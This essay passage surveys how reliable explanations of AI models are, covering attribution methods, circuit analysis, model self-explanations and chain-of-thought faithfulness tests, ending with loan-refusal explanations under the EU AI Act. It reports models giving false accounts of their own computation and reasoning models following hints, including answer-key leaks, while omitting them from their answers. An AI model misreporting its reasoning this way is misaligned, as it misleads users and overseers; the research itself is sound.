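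Two methods can give different results without either being wrong. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, a model's output is 1 − e^(−5x) and x is 1. The slope there is only 0.034, so a method that measures the effect of a tiny change assigns x little importance. Lowering x to 0 would reduce the output by 0.993, so a method with a baseline of 0 assigns x almost all the importance. Sarpong and Commey recommend treating a difference between two methods as a real disagreement only after checking that the methods explain the same output, define features in the same way, share a baseline and a way of handling missing features, and use enough samples. *GRANITE* (2026) adds that methods can also differ because they treat interactions differently.

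The explanation can also change when the model changes, even if the prediction stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same person. In 76.8 per cent of pairs, the models' three most important features were not all the same, and in 8 per cent the models had none of these features in common. A person's sex could be among the top three for one model and not for the other, so an audit might flag only one of the models. Both explanations can be correct, because they describe different models. But a bank could choose whichever accurate model gave the more acceptable explanation.

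Even tiny changes to a model can alter how an explanation ranks its features if those features carry overlapping information, as neighbouring words often do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In one test, the researchers made ten copies of a small language model, DistilBERT, and added slight random changes to each. For 88 per cent of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, the copies gave conflicting rankings of the two tokens more than a tenth of the time. Giving a phrase such as "very good" a single score would avoid having to rank its words against each other.

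When a model writes text, it may be unclear which output the scores explain. Suppose a model reads a loan application and writes "The applicant has high debts, so the bank should refuse." A method that explains the word "refuse" may give the highest score to "high debts", which the model has just written. That score may be correct, but it doesn't show which part of the application led the model to write about debts. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating such a score as an answer to a question about the prompt.

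### Accounts of internal mechanisms

An explanation of a mechanism is true if the components it names did what it describes when the model produced the output. It is partial if other components also contributed, and false if the named components contributed nothing or did something else.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of work on models' internal mechanisms, define two tests that researchers use to check such an account:

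necessity = 1 − (performance without the components ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only those components working ÷ normal performance

An explanation must also be complete, meaning that it includes everything important. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) test for completeness in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* by removing a circuit from the model. If the circuit contained everything important, the model should no longer be able to do the task.

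All three tests can go wrong. Suppose that two components, A and B, both take part in a task, and that a researcher has found only A:

| How A and B combine | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|
| **Either is enough** | 0 | 1 |
| **Both are needed** | 1 | 0 |
| **Each adds half** | ½ | ½ |

If either A or B is enough for the model to do the task, A looks irrelevant in the necessity test but looks like the whole explanation in the sufficiency test. A circuit can therefore pass the sufficiency test with a redundant component missing. If the model needs both, A looks useless in the sufficiency test, but a circuit containing only A still passes the completeness test, because removing A is enough to stop the model from doing the task.

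Chen and colleagues use two kinds of experiment together to distinguish these cases. In the first, they disturb one connection at a time in a normal run to find connections that the task needs. In the second, they restore one connection at a time in a disturbed run to find connections that are enough by themselves. A connection that matters only in the first experiment belongs to a group that the model needs together. One that matters only in the second has a substitute, and one that matters in both adds its own share of the effect.

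Backups that are idle in a normal run are harder to find. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy is so common in neural networks that tests of what would happen without a component will systematically miss causes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this in GPT-2 Small with the sentences about Mary and John. Removing three heads that supply the right name changed that name's lead, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, so the necessity of these heads was about 0.11. Removing them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The paper also proves that measuring single components in a normal run can fail to distinguish a completely idle backup from a component that does nothing, so its method removes the main heads first.

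A backup component that was idle when the model produced its answer doesn't belong in an explanation of that answer. But an engineer who plans to remove a harmful behaviour by disabling a circuit needs to know what will take over from it.

### How much a circuit leaves unexplained

Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. A circuit can also match the model well on average but miss other parts of its behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested a hand-built circuit that reproduced 95.6 per cent of the model's average lead for the right answer over the wrong one, but only 15.2 per cent of the model's errors.

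For example, suppose a model gets 98 of 100 sentences right by 4 points each and the other two wrong by 1 point each, for an average lead of 3.9 points. A circuit that gets all 100 right by 3.9 points matches that average but reproduces neither error. It could help explain why the model is usually right, but not why it made a mistake. The usual way of finding circuits has a similar problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that researchers average over all the examples of a task to get one circuit, without checking whether the model handles every example in the same way.

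Incomplete explanations are especially risky when people use them to show that a model is safe. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of researchers who examine 30 per cent of a model's computations and report that they found no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they searched, for example by reporting that they found no such circuit among the 10 per cent of connections with the highest scores.

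Even careful explanations of very small networks can be incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn group operations, such as combining two ways of rearranging a set of objects. A year later, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a framework that included them. If that framework is right, both earlier explanations described something real, but it would have been a mistake to treat either as complete.

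### What a component does

A component can matter to an output without doing the job that researchers attribute to it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, meaning the operation it performs, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. A power cable is relevant to everything a computer displays, but it doesn't choose the words on the screen. The capital-city neurons Yavuz studied were relevant to the model's answers, but their role wasn't to identify the right city.

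Hu and colleagues cite research on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a finch's brain disrupts its singing immediately, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers after a while. Hu and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that sudden silencing disturbs other regions that receive signals from the silenced one. Disabling a component can therefore exaggerate its role, though in language models self-repair can hide that role.

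To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what it is supposed to do and predicting which effects should follow, where and when they should appear, and what should stay the same. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did something similar when they wrote texts for which each retrieval mechanism would give a different answer.

Researchers also need to know how components depend on one another, which may require disabling several at once. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. An area in each half of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. The two sides might have maintained this activity independently, been redundant, or needed each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end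 of the delay. This suggests that the sides are partly redundant and that either can restore the other's activity. Researchers could not have established this by silencing only one side.

### What a model says about itself

Language models can also explain their own answers. A self-explanation is true if the reasons it gives helped produce the answer, partial if other reasons also helped, and false if it gives reasons that did not help.

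In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. If the estimate narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 would be the only number in that range that ends in 5. But when they asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens.

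Claude correctly said that the 6 and the 9 determined the last digit, but its claim that it carried the 1 appears to be false. The two accounts lead to different predictions, so carrying isn't just a simpler description of the same process. Suppose researchers replaced the activity in the last-digit path with its activity for 1 + 2. If Claude carried digits, there would be nothing to carry and the answer should be 83. If it combined a last digit with a separate estimate between 88 and 97, the answer should be 93.

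Lindsey and colleagues' account could be incomplete too. They traced the paths using a more readable substitute for parts of the model. Barez and colleagues warn that such a substitute can produce the same output in a different way, and so suggest mechanisms that the original model doesn't have.

A self-explanation can also be true but partial. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's debts and postcode, but mentions only the debts. Unlike the carried 1, which should be deleted from Claude's account, the debts are a real reason and should stay, with the postcode added. Leaving out the postcode could still do more harm than Claude's mistake, because it would hide that the model used it.

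### Whether reasoning models mention hints

Reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether these steps include what influenced the answer, researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, another that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, and a third that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. With hints like these, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as relying on the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases.

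The rate depended heavily on the method. Young's other method first searched for key phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement, then passed the remaining cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For some models the difference was much larger:

| Model | Judged by Claude | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale** | 89.9% | 97.6% |
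| **DeepSeek-R1** | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| **Seed-1.6-Flash** | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other. For hints about the professor, the rate across all models was 53.9 per cent by Claude's judgement and 97.3 per cent by the other method. The methods may differ because a model's output can mention a hint without stating that it influenced the answer. For example, a model that writes "the professor prefers B, but I will work it out myself" and then chooses B has mentioned the professor's opinion without giving it as a reason.

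The wording of the hints probably matters as well. Earlier tests by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which Young cites, found acknowledgement rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. In Young's tests, Claude judged that the models acknowledged the answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 per cent. A single rate for "reasoning models" would therefore mean little, even if every test used the same method.

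People who read only the final response may learn even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6 per cent of final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models recognize the influence and suppress it. But Young asked the models to select one answer, not to explain it, so some responses may have left out the hint because they gave few reasons of any kind.

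These experiments are good evidence that the chain of thought left out a cause. The model changed its answer when the hint was there, so the hint usually made a difference. They are weaker evidence that the reasons in the chain of thought were false, because a hint and an argument can both contribute to an answer. To test whether the argument contributed, researchers have to change it. Young describes work by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who shortened Claude models' reasoning or added mistakes to it, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied from task to task. If the answer stays the same when a step is removed, though, that step may have been redundant rather than false.

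We can also compare a model's explanations with one another. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models to decide whether two records described the same thing, rate the importance of each part of the records, and propose changes that would reverse the decision. ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1 often proposed changing parts that they had not rated as important. Claude-4.6 was more consistent. This comparison can identify explanations that need further checking, but it can't establish that an explanation is true.

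### What to ask about a refused loan

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organization bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one used to assess someone's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization has to explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The Article doesn't specify how to identify the main elements or how many to include.

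Suppose the applicant who earns 30 and owes 10 gets a letter that says, "We used an AI credit score, and the main element of our decision was your debts." The applicant should ask whether this explains the score or the refusal, and which other applicants the bank used for comparison. The model produced the score, but the bank refused the loan, perhaps after applying other rules or asking a member of staff. Debts were the main reason the applicant scored lower than the average applicant, but not the main reason they scored lower than the average successful applicant. The second comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know why others got a loan.

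The applicant should also ask whether debts were the only reason or one of several, and how much the letter leaves out. The phrase "main element" allows for other reasons, but a reader could easily miss that. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a language model wrote explanations from a few top features. Four features accounted for 72.3 per cent of the total attribution for an average applicant, so the information given to the model already left out more than a quarter. A letter based on those four could still give the main elements if it didn't present them as the complete explanation.

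Knowing which features have the most influence across all of a bank's customers doesn't show what decided one applicant's case. An explanation of that case has to be based on the model the bank used, because another model could reach the same decision for different reasons.

The bank could use a second method to help check the letter. If SHAP puts debts first and LIME puts home ownership first, the bank should find out whether the tools measure different things before it tells the applicant which factor mattered most. If they measure the same thing, the bank has no good grounds for naming only one of the two factors. Agreement between the tools would be reassuring, but less so if both used the same unrealistic inputs. Mahale's circuits show that even one general approach can give different results when analysts choose different settings.

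Finally, the applicant should ask whether the bank tested the causes together. Suppose that, instead of using the score, the bank refuses anyone who earns less than 32 or owes more than 8. This applicant earns too little and owes too much. If the bank changed only one figure at a time, the decision would stay the same, and the bank might wrongly conclude that neither income nor debts mattered. If it also changed both together, it would find that either one was enough for a refusal. A letter that mentioned only the debts would give a true reason, but an applicant who paid them off and applied again would still be refused because of their income.
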